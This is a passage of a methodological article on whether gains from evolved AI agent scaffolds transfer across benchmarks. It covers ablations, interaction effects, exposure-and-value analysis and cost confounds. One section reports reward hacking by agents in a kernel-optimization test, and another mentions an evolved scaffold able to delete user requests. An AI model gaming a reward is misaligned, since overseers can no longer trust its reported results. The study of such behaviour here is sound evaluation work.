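| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
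| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9 | 65.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex, AHE | 69.9 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex, Hyperagents | 69.9 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |

Fifteen of the 16 parts scored higher than the matching reminder. Four parts share each reminder score, so a reminder that scored low by chance would make all four look better. Even accounting for this, if the parts and reminders were equally good, 15 or more wins would happen only about once in 125 cases.

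The comparison with the seed is less impressive, since only 11 of the 16 parts beat it. The parts raised the seed's score by an average of 4.3 points on banking but only 0.3 on Terminal-Bench. With Codex on Terminal-Bench, all four parts beat the reminder, mainly because the reminder had lowered the score by 4.2 points. Only one of the four beat the seed, by 0.3 points. A control that lowers the score can make a useless component look useful, so a study should always report the plain seed's score alongside the control's.

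The reminders were also short. The banking reminder has 27 words, while part B of the Codex agent from AHE replaces the main prompt and a skill file and adds a second skill file with a six-part workflow. Some of part B's advantage may come from its extra text or from dividing the work into steps. A stricter control would be a workflow of the same length written for a different kind of task.

These experiments used the source benchmarks, including the tasks that had guided the search, so they help explain the source gains but don't show which parts transfer. For example, Part B of the Codex agent from Hyperagents added 6.2 points on banking. Its instructions include rules for formatting the arguments of banking tools, down to the order of the keys and the spaces after commas. Such rules could matter a great deal on one benchmark and not at all on another. The whole agent gained only 0.3 points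 on τ²-bench.

Higher spending may also explain some of the source gains. All five agents that improved on banking cost 5% to 26% more per attempt than their seeds. On Terminal-Bench, however, three of the four improved agents built on MiniSWE cost 9% to 17% less than their seed, so higher spending can't explain the gains of those three. The fourth cost about 1% more.

### When parts overlap or depend on each other

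Removing a component and adding it to the seed can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Removing part A from the Codex agent that Hyperagents evolved on banking lowers its score only from 36.9% to 36.5%, and removing part B raises it to 37.2%. These results suggest that neither part matters, but each adds more than 6 points to the seed on its own. Both parts tell the agent to look up the customer's account, check eligibility and follow exact rules for calling tools, so an agent that already has one part gains little from the other.

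In the Codex agent that Hyperagents evolved on Terminal-Bench, parts A and B each scored below the seed on their own, but the whole agent scored 2.7 points above it. Part A is an instruction to run a final check in a fresh shell, and part B installs software that such checks need, so the two plausibly work only together. But in the Terminal-Bench cases, the two parts don't include all of an agent's changes, so another edit could be responsible for the gain.

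The interaction measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. With S₀ for the seed's score, S_A and S_B for the seed with one part, and S_AB for both,

I = (S_AB − S₀) − (S_A − S₀) − (S_B − S₀).

Wang and colleagues estimated it for the four banking agents, where the two parts together make up the whole agent:

| | Interaction (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
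| MiniSWE, AHE | 0.0 | −4.5 to 4.9 |
| Codex, AHE | +2.1 | −2.2 to 6.2 |
| MiniSWE, Hyperagents | −6.3 | −11.7 to −1.2 |
| Codex, Hyperagents | −6.6 | −12.6 to −0.6 |

They read the two negative values as a sign that the parts interfere with each other, but overlap explains the values just as well. If two parts fix the same failures, together they will gain about as much as the better one alone, which is roughly what happened. Interference would make the whole agent score clearly lower than the better part alone, and the differences here are only 0.3 and 1.8 points.

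An interaction is also harder to measure than the effect of a single part. If the four scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of s, then the average effect of part A, with and without part B, has a standard error of s, while the interaction has one of 2s. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. Neither of the two negative estimates would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, though two such results out of four would be unusual if parts never interacted.

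### How often an edit acts, and what it is worth when it does

Xia and colleagues use a simple identity to describe how an edit can fail to transfer. Imagine running the same scaffold with and without the edit, using the same random draws. The two attempts are identical until the edit first affects one of them. If it never does, they have the same result, so only the attempts it affects can contribute to the gain. Let a be the share of attempts that the edit affects (its exposure), and v the average change in the success rate on those attempts (its value). The gain is then

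Δ = a × v.

For a source benchmark P and a target benchmark Q, adding and subtracting a_Q × v_P splits the difference between the two gains into two terms:

Δ_Q − Δ_P = (a_Q − a_P) × v_P + a_Q × (v_Q − v_P).

The first term is the change in exposure and the second is the change in value. In an invented example, a rule tells the agent to reread the task after its tests pass. On the source benchmark, the rule affects 40% of attempts and raises their success rate by 15 points, for a gain of 6 points. On the target, it affects 20% of attempts and raises their success rate by 5 points, for a gain of 1 point. Of the 5 points lost, 3 come from lower exposure (0.2 × 15) and 2 from lower value (0.2 × 10).

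A fall in exposure may mean that the rule needs a broader trigger, whereas a fall in value suggests that its advice suits the new tasks less well. But how the loss splits between the two depends on which is changed first in the calculation. If value is changed first, it accounts for 4 of the 5 points (0.4 × 10) and exposure for only 1 (0.2 × 5). It is therefore better to report exposure and value on both benchmarks than to report only the split.

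The identity also implies that an edit can't change the success rate by more than its exposure, which a simple log can record. If an evolved scaffold gains 5 points on a target benchmark and one of its rules affected 2% of attempts, that rule explains at most 2 of the 5 points. This limit doesn't help with an instruction that the agent always sees, because its exposure is 100%. For example, two of the eight rules that TransHarness added to Qwen Code give guidance at the start of every session.

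A log can show that an agent followed a rule without showing that the rule helped. On one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to make a Python package compatible with a new version of a library. After it had changed the code, a rule from TransHarness prompted it to look for an existing implementation. It found none, kept its change, reran the tests and passed all 11 of the benchmark's checks, whereas the seed's attempt had passed nine. Xia and colleagues present this as a successful transfer, but since the search found nothing, the agent may have succeeded for another reason.

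Measuring a rule's value takes an experiment. Researchers usually can't repeat the same random draws on a hosted model, but they can save the agent's state whenever the rule is about to apply, then continue from that point with and without its guidance. This can take far fewer attempts than comparing whole scaffolds. Suppose a rule affects 10% of attempts and raises their success rate by 30 points, for an overall gain of 3 points. Detecting that gain by running each scaffold once per task takes about 1,740 tasks if the outcome differs on 20% of them. With saved states, if half of the paired continuations end differently, the test needs 7.85 × (0.5 − 0.3²)/0.3², or about 36 states from different tasks, which would take about 360 attempts to collect.

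Xia and colleagues tested the timing and content of their rules separately on DeepSWE. Their rules act at a moment learned from the source tasks and prompt the agent to reassess the evidence. In other versions, the rules either acted at the first opportunity or prescribed a particular correction. The seed scaffold scored 73.2%.

| | Learned moment | First opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the evidence | 76.4% | 72.6% |
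| Make a prescribed correction | 65.5% | 66.4% |

Learned timing added 3.8 points when the rules prompted reassessment. The different timings used guidance of similar length and the same limits on how often rules could act, so neither explains the gain. But if the standard error is about the same as for TransHarness's overall gain, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the evidence for learned timing is weak.

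The effect of content is much larger, at 10.9 points, but most of it reflects harm from prescribed corrections rather than a benefit of reassessment. The version with prescribed corrections scored 7.7 points below the seed, while the full method scored only 3.2 points above it. Measuring how much reassessment contributes would require a version in which the rules act at the same moments but give only a neutral reminder.

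In a third comparison, a scaffold with a review of the proposed rules scored 76.4%, and one without the review scored 67.3%. The reviewed scaffold had seven rules and the other had fourteen, so the number of rules could account for some of the difference.

### What could explain AIDE²'s gains

The final AIDE² agent differs from its seed in several ways, and the published results help test whether some of these differences matter. Shorter prompts are a strong candidate. The final agent replaces the seed's full history of earlier attempts with a compact summary, which Srikanth and colleagues found made prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench, over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2 and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

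Three of those benchmarks limited the cost of each run, so an agent with cheaper prompts could take more steps. This could make the agent more efficient without improving its choice of experiments, and the advantage might shrink for users who limit steps instead of cost. On FML-Bench, where every agent had the same limit of 100 steps, the final agent still beat the seed, so extra steps probably don't explain the whole gain. Shorter prompts may also help the model find relevant information, and they prevent crashes. Five of the seed's 54 runs on FML-Bench ended early because of context-window errors. Giving the seed the summary and changing nothing else would measure how much of the gain comes from shorter prompts.

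Changes made after step 47 can't explain much of the improvement outside ALE-Bench. The agent from that step already had short prompts, and it had about 70% of the final agent's gain on ALE-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, its gain nearly matched or exceeded the final agent's.

The search policy changed too. The seed always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final agent assigns its drafts to five strategies, such as conservative changes or aggressive rewrites, and chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which favours strategies that have scored well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, the agent also develops its best solution under a different strategy. On one ALE-Bench task, nearly all of the seed's solutions descended from a single draft, while the final agent kept several lines of work going. The policy changes what the agent does, but finding out whether it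 raises the score would require testing the agent without it.

One explanation that seems plausible from the code, that a selection rule makes the final agent more robust, failed a direct test. The rule is intended to avoid solutions that scored well by luck, and it penalizes each candidate for its distance from the median of the top candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the runs from the outside benchmarks and found that it never changed which solution the agent chose, because the penalty preserves the order of the candidates. With a penalty of half the distance, for example, scores of 90, 80 and 70 become 85, 80 and 65.

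Another change affected how the search measured progress. The held-out scoring script for one task gave no credit for any test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the search repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair may still have raised the agent's grade without improving its research, and regrading the seed with the repaired script would show by how much. The repair can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks, which have their own scoring, but it does mean that code the search could edit could affect a held-out score.

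### Fewer cases of reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also report that AIDE² reduced reward hacking, although the search never selected for this. In their kernel test, reward hacking occurred in 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training run (55%) with the seed and in 12 (32%) with the final agent. It occurred in 15 with the agent from step 47 and in 15 with the human-engineered agent.

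The number of cases fell from 21 with the seed to 12 with the final agent. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for this drop if we treat the two agents' cases as independent. The human-engineered agent had 15 cases, and comparing it with the final agent gives p = 0.63. The first result is suggestive, but the second difference could easily be due to chance.

All agents faced the same 38 combinations, so a paired test is possible if researchers publish the result for each one. The net change from the seed is nine cases, but the p-value depends on how many cases got worse:

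| Hacked only by the seed | Hacked only by the final agent | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.16 |

Pairing could make the comparison with the seed fairly strong evidence, or it could weaken it. It couldn't provide strong support for the claim about the human-engineered agent, because p would be 0.25 even if three cases improved and none got worse. If several combinations use the same kernel, the analysis should also group them, which would probably weaken both results.

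A lower rate of reward hacking could mean that the final agent became more honest or that it became worse at optimizing kernels. Only kernels that run more than 2% faster in isolation can count as reward hacking, so an agent that rarely speeds up a kernel has few opportunities to hack. Comparing how many kernels passed the 2% threshold, and how much faster they made training, would distinguish the two explanations.

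Every code-writing prompt in the final agent includes an instruction to prefer solutions that generalize to hidden data, which might reduce hacking. Srikanth and colleagues don't claim that this instruction is the cause. They write that the rates don't show which rewrites were responsible, and that it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance or whether some are unused leftovers. A simple first step would be to remove the instruction and repeat the kernel test.

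### Writing an update and benefiting from it

The effect of an edit also depends on the model that uses the scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates two abilities that most studies measure together. "Harness-updating" is a model's ability to turn records of past attempts into useful changes to the scaffold, and "harness-benefit" is its ability to solve more tasks with an improved scaffold. In the paper's setup, an agent works through a stream of tasks while an "evolver" revises the agent's prompts, skills, memory and tools.

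According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the summary *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution*, a model's ability to write useful updates hardly depends on how good it is at solving tasks. Updates written by the small model Qwen3.5-9B led to gains comparable to those from Claude Opus 4.6. Mid-tier models benefited more from updates than strong models did, and weak models benefited little.

According to the paper, weak models gain little because some don't activate the relevant part of the scaffold and others activate it but don't follow it faithfully. These problems correspond closely to low exposure and low value. A scaffold that fails to help a second model may therefore still have useful content, and researchers can check the logs to see whether the model ever used it.

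The finding about updates needs more caution because "comparable" gains are a null result, which is evidence of equality only if the experiment could have detected a meaningful difference. By contrast, HarnessOpt-Bench found that the choice of editing model changed the normalized gain by 0.14 on average. The two results may be compatible, because HarnessOpt-Bench tests models on improving deliberately basic scaffolds, which could reward programming skill more than revising prompts and skills does.

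When the same model writes and uses the edits, a poor result can mean that it wrote bad edits or that it used them badly. In the multi-task study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points after writing a routine that could delete the user's requests. A stronger model might have recovered from this, even though it looks like a bad edit. Running Luna's scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol's scaffold with Luna, would separate the quality of the edits from the ability to use them. The full comparison needs all four combinations of scaffold and model, plus a run of the seed scaffold with each model.

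### Wording that fits the evidence

A claim about the cause of a transfer gain can be worded to match the tests that support it. All the evidence in the table must come from the target benchmark.

| Evidence | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| The score rose, but the interval includes zero | "The scaffold scored higher in this test, but the difference may be due to chance." |
| Clear gain over the seed | "This scaffold does better than its seed on tasks like these." |
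| Clear gain at the same cost per task | "Higher spending per task does not explain the gain." |
| Logs show that a component often acted | "This component may have contributed to the gain." |
| Removing the component clearly lowers the score | "The evolved scaffold depends on this component here." |
| Adding it to the seed helps more than a matched reminder that does no harm | "This component helps the seed here, and its specific content matters." |
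| It helps on several unrelated benchmarks where researchers predicted that it would, and not where they predicted that it wouldn't | "This component corrects a weakness that these kinds of task have in common." |

Only the last row comes close to a claim about general principles, and it requires a prediction that could fail. In one DeepSWE task, a TransHarness rule prompted the agent to recheck the requirements after its own tests had passed. The agent found an untested case, wrote a test for it and fixed the code. It then passed all 43 of the task's specific tests, compared with 41 for the seed. If the rule works because agents trust incomplete tests, it should help on tasks where the visible tests miss behaviour described in the instructions, and make little difference where those tests cover everything.
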